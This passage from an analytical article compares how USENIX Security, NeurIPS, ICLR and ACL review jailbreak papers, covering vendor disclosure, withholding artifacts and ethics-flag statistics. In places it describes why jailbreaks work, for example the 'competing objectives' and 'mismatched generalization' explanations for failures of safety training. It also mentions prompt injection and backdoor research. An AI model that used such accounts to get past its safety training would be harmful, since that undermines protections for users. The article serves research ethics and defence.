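The 2026 guidelines separately cover tests on live services without the consent of the people who run or use them. USENIX specifically includes interfaces that give access to "otherwise non-public algorithms or models", which describes a commercial chatbot well.

Before such a test, researchers must carefully analyse what resources it could take from the provider, including computing time and human effort, and whether it could damage the system or affect other customers. They should look for ways to reduce even small risks, by running fewer tests or using another method, even one that takes more work. In the paper, they must justify their method and explain why any remaining risk was unavoidable.

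For most jailbreak studies, the computing cost is probably trivial to a large AI company. Staff time may matter more. If the company has people who investigate suspicious accounts, 4,000 requests about weapons and fraud could take up much of their week. Researchers could prevent this by asking the company for permission first, but the company might then treat their account differently from an ordinary one, which would spoil the measurement.

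The rule on terms of service is looser. Authors whose experiments violate a provider's terms must at least have assessed the risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate in their circumstances. A justification helps reviewers, but USENIX accepts that some authors will want to leave out some or all of the details. This is sensible, since a detailed account would admit the violation in writing. Without those details, reviewers may have to trust that the team considered the question.

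Jailbreak researchers bear some of the risk of breaking a chatbot's terms of service and some of the effects of reading harmful text. The guidelines ask authors to explain how they considered their own researchers' wellbeing and to take account of power within the group, so that the most junior members are free to make the decision that is right for them. A doctoral student may well be the one who grades hundreds of responses and whose name is on the chatbot account.

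### Which jailbreak papers are in scope

The chairs can reject a jailbreak paper before review for being out of scope as well as on ethical grounds. In 2025, USENIX listed "Security of AI" among its topics without a warning. Since 2026, it has warned authors under that topic to read the scope rules if they want to avoid desk rejection.

For 2027, as in 2026, USENIX Security lists jailbreaks among its examples of relevant attacks, but it describes itself as a systems security venue and requires machine learning work to matter to the broader systems security community. Authors must also provide a threat model that covers the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is.

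The team in the example could describe its attacker as someone with an ordinary paid account who can't see the model's weights. The parts open to attack would include the model and any filters on its inputs and outputs. For generality, the team could report results on several models and several kinds of request. For practicality, it could give the number of attempts and the cost of each success, and say whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

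A paper can do all that and still fail the test of relevance. USENIX does not define relevance precisely, but it excludes work that mainly improves a model's functionality or its resistance to random noise, and it requires papers on robustness to involve an adversary who deliberately interferes with the system. Jailbreak papers easily meet that requirement because they always involve an adversary.

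The doubtful cases are probably papers that study a model in isolation. A jailbreak that makes an assistant with access to email forward private messages clearly concerns the security of a larger system. But if a paper tests only downloaded models and presents a new method that raises the success rate on a standard set of requests from 84% to 88%, the chairs might reasonably think it belongs at a machine learning conference. The list of relevant attacks includes jailbreaks, but that doesn't guarantee such a paper a review.

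Authors also have to choose the right topic. USENIX assigns papers by the security problem they address, so an attack on a machine learning system that detects phishing websites goes under web security. A paper that measures attacks on language models in general goes under the security of machine learning, as a benchmark of prompt injection did. (Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page.)

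### Releasing the attack

USENIX also tightened its rules on artifacts. For 2025, authors had to share their artifacts by default between acceptance and the final paper deadline. For 2026, they had to provide them at submission so that reviewers could use them.

USENIX's 2026 call lets authors withhold dangerous artifacts "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed", with an explanation in the "Open Science" appendix. This wording suits ordinary software, where researchers can publish their attack code once most users have installed a patch.

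It is harder to say when the defences against a jailbreak are in place. The company may have blocked the prompts in the paper, but small variations might still work. It may replace the model a few months later without fixing the old one. For a downloadable model, the defences may never be in place. An author could cite any of these facts to justify keeping the prompts private indefinitely, and USENIX doesn't set a date for reconsidering that decision.

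For 2027, USENIX describes the exception more briefly as "adversarial risk" and does not mention defences. It also distinguishes showing an artifact to reviewers from releasing it to the public. Authors should submit everything they can, including material they will never publish, and mark which items must stay private. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may use these items, and those members must keep them confidential.

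The sharing method is less reassuring. Authors print an anonymous link to the files in the paper's appendix, without any tracking, so that reviewers remain anonymous too. The files must stay online until the deadline for shepherd approval, more than three months after submission. Someone who stole the PDF could therefore open the files too, and the authors would have no record of who had opened them. A jailbreak team might therefore submit the chatbot's responses but withhold the prompts even from reviewers, who could then check whether the responses were harmful but not whether the attack had produced them.

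Even with the prompts, reviewers may be unable to repeat the attack on a commercial chatbot. If the authors followed the 2026 disclosure rule, the company knew about the jailbreak before any reviewer did and may already have blocked it. If it has, the reviewers have to rely on saved responses.

### The 2027 reversal

The first change USENIX lists for 2027 is that the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". Authors who include one may choose its title, so papers should no longer go unreviewed because of a misnamed heading. If the ethics discussion is missing or inadequate, the committee may ask for more information during the review.

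Reviewers still have to evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The amount of analysis the chairs expect has changed. They write that "the common case, involving established research approaches, will be straightforward" and will need only limited ethical analysis. They want authors and reviewers to focus mainly on cases with a new or substantial risk of harm.

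A jailbreak paper could fit either description. Sending a fixed set of harmful requests to a model is now an established approach, but such a paper usually presents a new attack, which can bring a new risk. The best reading is probably that a team testing known jailbreaks on a downloaded model has an ordinary case, while a team with a new attack on a commercial chatbot should write the full analysis.

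This approach is somewhat at odds with the 2026 guidelines, which warned authors not to assume that the ethical reasoning behind earlier work applies to their own. Yet the 2027 chairs encourage authors to consult those guidelines for examples and methods of analysis.

That reference is also nearly all that remains of the disclosure rule. The 2027 call contains no requirement to notify vendors, no deadline for doing so and no warning that papers may be rejected if their authors wait. It mentions disclosure only in the anonymity rules, which allow authors to report vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during the review. A reviewer who learned that a team had kept a serious jailbreak from the company could still recommend rejection and cite the 2026 guidelines as good practice, but the authors could fairly answer that nobody had required them to follow those guidelines.

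| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | Mandatory | Mandatory stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative | Strongly encouraged |
| Telling the vendor | Follow "ethical disclosure practices" | On discovery, unless the authors justify a delay | No rule in the call; the 2026 guidelines serve as a resource |
| When artifacts are due | After acceptance, before the final paper | With the submission | Within three days of the submission deadline |
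| Special scope test for machine learning | No | Yes | Yes |

USENIX gives no explicit reason for making the appendix optional, but the chairs' remarks about the common case suggest that they thought the old rule produced too much routine text for too little benefit. Six of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had made the same complaint, saying that some work, such as cryptography and the analysis of code on one's own computer, did not need an in-depth ethics discussion. USENIX had earlier answered this objection by saying that it expected ethics to play a role in every submission because the conference focuses on applications.

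The change saves cryptographers a chore, but for jailbreak research it would have made more sense to drop the compulsory essay and keep the disclosure rule. An email to the vendor takes less time than a stakeholder analysis and does more to protect chatbot users. IEEE S&P has kept its disclosure deadline for 2027. At USENIX Security, whether a vendor is told about a jailbreak may now depend on whether a reviewer asks about disclosure.

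## Ethics review of jailbreak papers at NeurIPS and ICLR

Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR sets a deadline for authors to tell a company about a jailbreak. NeurIPS tells authors to follow the company's disclosure procedures but doesn't ask for evidence that they did. ICLR's code of ethics and author guidelines don't mention notifying companies. Reviewers at both conferences can flag a paper if they are worried about an attack. Of the two, only NeurIPS has published counts of flagged papers. Its reviewers flag about 3% or 4% of submissions and seldom agree on which ones.

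### What the two codes require

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. Under its disclosure rule, authors "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This wording appears in both the standalone code and the 2026 handbook.

The NeurIPS code recommends this rather than requiring it. The measure appears in a list introduced with "We propose" and has no deadline. The code also leaves the company to decide what researchers should do. If the company asks them to wait 90 days, they should presumably do so, but if it has no procedure that covers jailbreaks, the code gives them nothing to follow.

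In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate a breach of the code even after publication. Penalties include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions. In theory, a team could lose a published paper for never contacting the vendor, but failing to follow a single "should" in the code would probably not be enough.

The NeurIPS code also prohibits circulating work that "facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this would exclude a large share of jailbreak papers, but NeurIPS publishes such papers, so the organisers evidently interpret the rule more narrowly. The passage on security is easier to apply. It says that researchers whose work could open vulnerabilities in deployed systems should recommend or implement protections. A team could satisfy this by proposing a defence, without contacting the company that runs the system.

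Authors must also complete a checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes as a series of yes/no questions about reproducibility, transparency and ethics. One item concerns safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, reflecting the code's rule that high-risk models need safeguards "to allow for controlled use". Jailbreak researchers seldom release models. If they release something dangerous, it is more likely to be a file of prompts, and they have to decide whether the item applies to it. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This encourages honest answers but puts little pressure on authors to add safeguards.

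ICLR's code is older. It was last reviewed in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so jailbreak authors in 2023 and 2026 worked under the same text. The organisers describe it as a set of principles and not as prescriptive. Its closest equivalent to a vendor notification rule is a line about disclosing a system's potential problems "to the appropriate parties, including any party that may deploy the system". A reviewer could read this as a duty to notify the company that runs a chatbot, since that company deploys it. But the line appears between one on being honest about one's qualifications and one on conflicts of interest, and it was probably meant for people describing their own systems.

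In its 2027 guidelines, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page for papers that raise questions under its code of ethics. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", so a jailbreak paper is an obvious candidate. The statement is optional, however, and a team need not say whether it warned the company whose AI it attacked. ICLR does require a statement on how the team used AI tools to prepare the paper.

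The two conferences also handle supporting files differently. NeurIPS reviewers must keep submitted code and data confidential, so a team can show them its working prompts without publishing them. At ICLR, files that authors upload with the paper become public along with it, so a team that didn't know this could publish its whole attack by accident. Authors who want to keep code private can wait until the discussion opens and post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see.

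### When a reviewer should raise the flag

NeurIPS has changed how reviewers flag papers for ethics review more than it has changed its code of ethics. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without saying why. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers named no area of concern for 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers. Someone had to read all 115 to look for a problem, and 103 had no apparent one. From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern.

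NeurIPS has since raised its threshold for flagging papers. In its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), it told reviewers to flag "any questionable papers". On the 2026 form, it asks them to flag only major concerns, meaning ones that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". Reviewers choose from eight areas of concern, of which "Safety and security" is the natural one for a jailbreak paper. NeurIPS also tells them not to lower the paper's score for the same concern before the ethics review.

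At NeurIPS, a reviewer who is already sure of a major ethical problem doesn't need an ethics expert and should take it to the area chair. The conference can then ask for a revision or reject the paper. One of NeurIPS's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the "dual-use implications" of its method, or how people could use it for harm as well as good. A jailbreak paper that doesn't mention misuse fits this example well, so it might never reach an ethics reviewer.

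The 2026 threshold works badly for vendor notification. A team that hasn't told the company can fix this with an email, so a reviewer may reasonably decide that the omission doesn't deserve rejection and not flag the paper. Then nobody asks the team to notify the company. Area chairs might still catch the problem because their 2026 instructions keep the older wording about "questionable papers".

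The higher threshold also seems odd because it reserves ethics review for papers that may deserve rejection, while the process the ethics chairs describe appears to be mostly advisory. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) writes that the process is neither disciplinary nor punitive and that rejections are rare. When the conference did reject papers for gross violations of the code, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

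Reviewers can also act on ethical concerns through the score alone. The top two grades on NeurIPS's six-point scale require a paper to have "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and unaddressed ones are a reason for the lowest grade. A reviewer could mark down a jailbreak paper for this reason without flagging it for ethics review, and a resulting rejection wouldn't appear in any ethics statistics.

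### What happens after the flag

In 2026 each NeurIPS ethics reviewer took up to five papers. The main review period ran from July 6 to July 20, with emergency reviews until August 13. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers decide whether the flagged concern is valid, look for others that the first reviewer missed, and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The authors don't have to eliminate it. For a jailbreak paper, an ethics reviewer might suggest withholding some prompts, adding a defence or contacting the company.

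Under the 2023 guidelines, only the area chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, acting on the ethics reviewers' recommendations. The 2026 handbook gives that decision to the programme chairs. This should make decisions more consistent, since a few people now see all the serious cases.

ICLR's procedure is simpler. Every reviewer answers the two ethics questions on the form, and the area chair works with the programme chairs and an ethics board to resolve any concerns. For the 2026 meeting, ICLR released reviews on November 11, 2025, and let reviewers raise ethical concerns until November 26. By then, outsiders could have been discussing a jailbreak for two weeks, and its authors could no longer remove it.

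### How many papers reviewers flag

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Outcomes in the chairs' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 papers about datasets |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not given |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | Not given | Not given |
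| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | Not given | Not given |

The 2022 total of flagged papers is uncertain. The table uses the preliminary figure from NeurIPS (2023), but Luccioni and colleagues had earlier counted 500, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track.

None of these reports counts jailbreak papers. Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers in 2023, 91 of them for "privacy and security", but that area also covers papers that mishandle personal data. The counts in the table also stop just as jailbreak papers were becoming common. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers submissions, acceptances and negligent reviewers, but not ethics flags. At the 2023 rate of 3.2%, main-track reviewers would have flagged about 690 papers in 2025.

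ICLR's report on 2026 describes enforcement of its Code of Ethics, but the cases concern the use of language models to write and review papers. The organisers treated undisclosed use as a breach of the code.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) is the oldest and fullest account. It describes one main-track rejection on ethical grounds. The chairs rejected the paper because they thought its authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. All eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually published. The datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and rejected one of them partly over ethics.

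Bengio and colleagues also listed the problems that ethics reviewers met most often. One was researchers' failure to adequately disclose attacks on publicly deployed systems before publication. So missing vendor notification was already a familiar complaint at NeurIPS two years before the code and the first wave of jailbreak papers. The retrospective doesn't give the number of such cases or of researchers who then contacted the vendor.

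### The same paper, flagged and unflagged

In 2021, as part of an experiment on the consistency of reviewing, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions on all subjects to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. This is a better test of how consistently papers are flagged than comparing a flagged jailbreak paper with an unflagged one that carried a similar risk.

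When one committee flagged a paper for ethics review, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees were responding to something in the papers. But the risk was the same for both committees in each pair, and only one of them flagged the paper in 39 of the 42 cases where either did.

Ethics reviewers also disagreed on some papers. Among papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers found an issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and only one did in the remaining 26%.

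These results are five years old, and NeurIPS has improved its forms and guidance since. Reviewers might also agree more about jailbreak papers than about most others because the potential for harm is obvious. Still, many reviewers at a machine learning conference may see attacks on models as ordinary research, and those who have read many such papers are perhaps less likely to flag another.

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags may have hurt those papers' chances, but Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented. Those papers would have done badly anyway.

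In 2021 and 2022 the chairs ran keyword searches to find papers that reviewers should have flagged, such as those on facial recognition. They could easily do the same for "jailbreak". This would treat similar papers alike, whoever reviewed them. It would also take a lot of work, because at two ethics reviews per paper and five papers per ethics reviewer, 200 extra papers would require 80 more reviewers. It would take less work to send authors whose papers matched the search one automatic question about whether they had told the vendor.

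### *Jailbroken* at NeurIPS 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was one of the first jailbreak papers that NeurIPS reviewed after adopting the code, and among the most prominent. Wei and colleagues investigated why attacks on safety-trained models succeed and how people can create them. They proposed two explanations. Under "competing objectives", a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals, as when its skill at following instructions works against its training to refuse. Under "mismatched generalization", safety training fails to carry over to an area in which the model is capable. NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation, as it does with only a small fraction of accepted papers.

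The two explanations in *Jailbroken* help developers because they suggest where safety training falls short, and they help attackers for the same reason. The 2023 guidelines called for defences or other mitigations for a new attack, so an ethics reviewer could have asked what developers should do about each weakness. Withholding the explanations would have defeated the purpose of the paper. The details of particular attacks are easier to withhold, since readers can follow the general argument without a working prompt.

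The paper starts from attacks on early releases of ChatGPT, a commercial product with an obvious vendor to notify, so the code's sentence about disclosure procedures applies to this kind of research. But the code didn't require anyone at NeurIPS to check whether those procedures were followed.

Wei and colleagues made the paper public on July 5, 2023, five months before the conference. NeurIPS began its main ethics reviews on July 15 in 2024 and on July 6 in 2026. If the 2023 schedule was similar, the paper was already public before an ethics reviewer would have been asked about it, which would have limited what the reviewer could achieve.

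A reviewer would have less reason to flag the same paper in 2026 than in 2023, because under the new form a flag requires a concern serious enough to justify rejection. A paper that explains why safety training fails would probably not raise such a concern, even if its authors had told nobody about their findings beforehand.

A NeurIPS paper may have had an ethics review that doesn't appear on its public page. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label submissions as flagged while the ethics review is under way, and it publishes the ethics reviews of accepted papers only if the authors agree. The published reviews are probably more favourable than the unpublished ones, since authors have little reason to release a review that criticises them.

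### A proposal for controlled disclosure

Under NeurIPS's code, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but limit the release of anything with a high risk of misuse. These provisions conflict when the evidence in a jailbreak paper is itself risky to release, and the code doesn't settle what authors should do in that case.

The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) addresses claims that a model is safe, not papers that attack one. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts but keeps the attempts secret, nobody else can tell whether the model is robust or the attempts were weak. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion" because researchers share code and data for routine results but withhold them for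 the claims that affect whether a company releases a model.

They don't want NeurIPS to force the release of dangerous material. They want it to stop treating secrecy as a reason to waive reproducibility, and to make the strength of a claim depend on who has been able to check it:

| Level of disclosure | Who sees the evidence | What authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the results support |
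| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background only, not that a model is safe enough to release |

The rules would apply when authors use their results to argue that a highly capable model is safe enough or that its protections are adequate. They would also apply to any evaluation of certain dangerous capabilities, such as whether a jailbroken model could help someone build a biological weapon, whatever the result. Most jailbreak papers would be exempt because they only report a success rate on a benchmark.

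Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the scheme over three years. In the first year, authors would answer five new checklist questions, list their safety claims and state the exact model version they tested. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours per paper. Public labels and penalties would follow in the third.

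The case for this is strongest for papers on defences. A reviewer can't judge a defence without knowing what it was tested against, and the authors may have good reason not to publish a set of working jailbreaks. The current rules allow them to show the set to NeurIPS reviewers in confidence but don't require it. Readers of the final paper can't tell whether anyone outside the team has examined the jailbreaks.

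The confidential evidence could leak, as submissions were stolen from CCS and identities were exposed at ICLR within a few months of each other. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep the files off the conference's servers and place them with government AI safety institutes or independent evaluators, which would log access and forbid local copies. This would address the risk fairly well, at least for five papers a year.

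The harder objection to stricter rules is that AI companies don't need NeurIPS, and the rules would give them another reason to publish safety claims in their own reports, where no reviewer can demand the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is itself informative.

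This reply is only partly convincing. One of their main illustrations of the problem is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the company made its safety case in its own technical and risk reports, which a NeurIPS rule would not have affected. Such a rule might mostly affect university researchers, who need the publication more and whose claims usually matter less to decisions about releasing a model. The first-year checklist still seems worth trying because it takes authors a few hours at most and requires no secure facilities. The confidential panel is harder to justify until companies show that they would submit evidence to it.

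## Ethics checks and disclosure in ACL papers

ACL Rolling Review has a compulsory checklist, an ethics flag and a pool of ethics reviewers, but no rule on telling a company about a jailbreak. It doesn't even have an equivalent of NeurIPS's weak sentence about following the system owner's disclosure procedures. In a study of 80 security papers from the field, none reported notifying a vendor.

### The route to an ACL conference

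The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs an annual meeting, also called ACL, and several sister conferences. These include EMNLP, which covers empirical methods in natural language processing (NLP), and regional meetings such as EACL in Europe.

Authors submitting to ACL Rolling Review choose one topic area, which the organisers use to find reviewers. There is no area for security, so a team submitting a jailbreak paper has to pick something like "Language Modeling" or "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", and will probably get reviewers who specialise in that subject.

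Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has guaranteed a review only to papers submitted with a qualified reviewer or chair. Other papers enter a lottery for the remaining places. ACL Rolling Review introduced this rule after 38% of its May 2026 submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Authors may nominate someone outside their team, so security researchers who are new to natural language processing can still get a guaranteed review if they know someone qualified in the field.

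Reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 to 5. A 4 means the reviewer recommends it for the conference itself, and a 3 for *Findings*, a companion publication for sound papers that don't make the main programme. The 2025 ACL Rolling Review form has separate text boxes for ethical problems, and its score descriptions don't mention such problems. Unlike NeurIPS reviewers, ACL reviewers aren't told to lower the score if they dislike how a team handled disclosure, so the text boxes matter more.

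### What the checklist asks about risk

Every submission comes with the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which has 23 questions. Authors answer "yes" and name the relevant section of the paper, answer "no" and explain why, or mark the question as not applicable.

Question A2 applies to every paper: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review's guidance lists adversarial attacks as an example of a security risk. It encourages authors to consider who might be harmed by misuse, and suggests citing work on mitigations such as restricted access to models or "providing defenses in addition to attacks". NeurIPS also suggests defences as a mitigation.

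A team submitting a jailbreak paper can truthfully answer "yes" on the form after writing two sentences about misuse. It can also answer "no", which isn't a reason for rejection if the team justifies it. The chairs may desk-reject a paper if the team systematically fails to name sections or give justifications, but they would be checking how the team filled in the form.

ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences would include their completed checklists, so outsiders can now see the answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from the checklists of 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. They judged 44.9%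 of the justifications for "no" answers to be poor, because these were very short or empty, and found logical contradictions in 6% of checklists.

Those figures cover every subject at the conference. Someone writing about Finnish grammar may be right to see no risk in their paper, and the guidance expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. So the 53% isn't a rate for jailbreak papers, whose authors would find it harder to deny that anyone could misuse an attack. The empty justifications are more worrying because they show how little effort authors could make and still pass review, even though reviewers are supposed to use the checklist as part of their evidence. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would stop blank answers but also invite the kind of padding that annoyed people at USENIX Security.

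### How a paper reaches an ethics reviewer

A reviewer or an area chair can flag a paper but must give a reason. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that ethical problems never justify desk rejection but may justify an extra round of review.

Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that a "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no justification or one such as "None". They also asked reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it lacked an ethics section, which is optional, or because it dealt with a sensitive topic. Their examples are datasets on subjects like misinformation, but the same reasoning applies to papers on attacks. "This is a jailbreak paper" is therefore not a good reason for a flag, though it would probably be enough to say that the graders had to read hundreds of violent responses without support.

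The flag sends an email to the ethics chairs, who decide whether the paper needs a full ethics review. For ACL 2025, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a 48-hour target for this first check and asked for two ethics reviewers per paper where possible. The ethics reviewers relate each problem to the ACL code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. The ethics chairs then pass recommendations to the programme chairs and area chairs.

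ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* gives the results for four recent conferences:

| Conference | Flagged | Given an ethics review | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | Not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The share of flagged papers that went on to a full review rose from 14% at ACL 2024 to 59% at ACL 2025. This may be because flagging improved or because ethics chairs were more willing to send papers to full review. Of the 154 papers reviewed at ACL 2025, 24 had no real issues and 68 had minor ones.

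The zeros for EACL 2026 may have more to do with coordination than with the papers. According to the remarks beside them, the ethics chair didn't meet the programme chairs until after authors had received their decisions, and some area chairs may have acted on the ethics reviews themselves. They are entitled to do so, as the ACL Ethics Committee writes in its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* that the committee's existence shouldn't discourage reviewers or area chairs from rejecting papers over ethics. Such rejections don't necessarily appear in the table. The committee also doesn't break its figures down by topic, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the ten papers rejected at ACL 2025 was about jailbreaks.

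### The missing rule on vendors

Vendor notification doesn't appear in the current call for papers, the checklist guidance, the reviewer guidelines or the flagging guidelines. It is also absent from the instructions for ethics reviewers and from the ethics committee's advice to researchers.

An ethics reviewer could still cite the ACL code's duty to avoid harm and, since ethics reviewers have to propose remedies, ask the authors to email the vendor. But ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research in the field. If hardly anyone in the field notifies vendors, a team that doesn't is within those norms. Under this test, ethics reviewers can flag teams that depart from a custom but can't easily start a new one.

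The gap also creates a problem for reviewers who work for AI companies. They may receive a paper describing a jailbreak of their own employer's chatbot. Rolling Review's confidentiality rules forbid them from passing it on, even though the company could use the information to protect its users. This conflict would not arise if the authors had already told the company. Security researchers have debated a version of this dilemma for ordinary software, and it is one of several that Lent and colleagues borrow in the study of 80 papers.

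### Eighty security papers

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), published in the ACL's journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, examined whether researchers who attack and defend language models follow the ethical customs of computer security. Leon Derczynski, a co-author, was also a chair of ACL's publication ethics committee in December 2024, so the criticism came partly from inside ACL.

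They searched the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive, for "security" together with "adversarial", "backdoor", "data recreation", "inversion" or "instance encoding". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They then read titles, and abstracts where a title was unclear, to remove irrelevant papers. A search in January 2024 produced 60 papers from 2019 to 2023, and another that November added 20 from 2024.

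They looked for a discussion of ethics first in a dedicated section, then in the places where authors usually put such remarks. If they found nothing, they searched the whole paper for words beginning with "ethic". They checked the likely sections and footnotes for coordinated disclosure, then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They also followed links to code to see whether the files were there.

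| What Lent and colleagues looked for | Result in 80 papers |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 papers (51%) |
| Discussion of possible misuse | 37% |
| Statement of coordinated disclosure | None |
| No usable code (none released, a broken link or an empty repository) | 36% |

Authors disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Those who studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, mentioned misuse most often, and those who studied adversarial attacks mentioned it least. Several authors who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse a defence, but another team pointed out that attackers could study one to get around it. English featured in 97% of the papers, and only one paper studied a language that Lent and colleagues considered truly low-resource, Tibetan.

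To check how much of the field the sample covered, the team gathered the 223,078 works that cite 11 widely cited papers and filtered them for words related to security. That left 2,782 publications. About 200 were at ACL venues, and the sample included 70 of those.

The 51% is the most reliable result, since any paper can discuss ethics whatever model it studies. The zero for disclosure is harder to interpret because many of the papers had no obvious vendor to notify. Some attacked small models that the authors had trained themselves. Others used BERT and RoBERTa, older models that anyone can download. Lent and colleagues argue that Google and Meta still distribute these and could be told. That is true, but neither company could recall the existing copies, so an author in 2021 might reasonably have seen little point in telling them. Even the group of victim models labelled "GPT" mixes OpenAI's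 commercial GPT-3.5 with downloadable models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J.

The upper limit on the disclosure rate depends heavily on how many of the 80 papers had a vendor to notify. If all 80 had one and were a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to 3.7% at the usual 95% level. If only 20 had one, the limit would be about 14%, which is still low but consistent with a minority of careful authors disclosing. Some teams may also have contacted a company without saying so in the paper, and the coding would record this as no disclosure.

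The study is weaker on jailbreaks. "Jailbreak" wasn't a search term, and part of the sample predates the first wave of jailbreak papers in 2023. Lent and colleagues excluded preprints because they hadn't been peer reviewed, and both examples they give, by Zou and colleagues and by Mehrotra and colleagues, are about jailbreaks. The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether authors have changed their habits since.

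The 36% figure for missing code includes both broken links and deliberate decisions to withhold code. Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failure because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from its description. For a jailbreak paper, however, withholding the code may be a precaution, which USENIX Security explicitly allows.

### Whether software disclosure suits language models

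Lent and colleagues recommend that authors contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. For downloadable models, they suggest a best effort, such as posting an issue on the model's hosting site or emailing the people who wrote its paper. If there is nobody to coordinate with, authors should consider warning a computer emergency response team or another trusted group, and explain their decision in the paper. They should release code when appropriate and otherwise give their reasons.

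They want authors to think about harm when designing a study, including the harm of not doing it. They also call for more work on languages other than English, in consultation with the people who speak them.

Lent and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a company often can't patch a language model as it would ordinary software. They add that disclosure is hard to scale. NLP researchers are under pressure to test as many models as they can, and although a computer can run an experiment on 20 models overnight, somebody has to write to the 20 developers and deal with the replies.

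Jailbreaks are also difficult to disclose because they often work only some of the time. A company that tries a reported prompt twice and gets two refusals may conclude that there is no problem. Authors therefore need to send the company a success rate and the test conditions, which takes more work than describing an ordinary bug.

Lent and colleagues answer that a warning is useful even without a patch, because it lets the company decide whether to retrain the model or accept the risk, and advise its users. This argument is convincing for a commercial chatbot but much less so for a downloadable model that its developer abandoned three years ago. There, 90 days of silence would mainly delay the people who might build a defence, and emailing the developer on the day of publication would do nearly as much good.

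Writing to many vendors is a real burden, but it is easy to exaggerate because a handful of companies run the most widely used chatbots. ACL also tells reviewers to ask for tests on closed commercial models only if the paper's claim depends on them, so a team studying downloadable models shouldn't have to attack five chatbots to satisfy a reviewer. CCS demands generality, which pushes authors to test more chatbots.

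ACL Rolling Review could therefore adopt a narrow version of the recommendation without taking on all the rules of a security conference. It would only need to add a line to question A2 asking authors who attacked a live service whom they told and when. Authors would answer in a sentence, and because the conferences now publish the checklists, readers could see who had left the answer blank.

### What jailbreak authors disclosed

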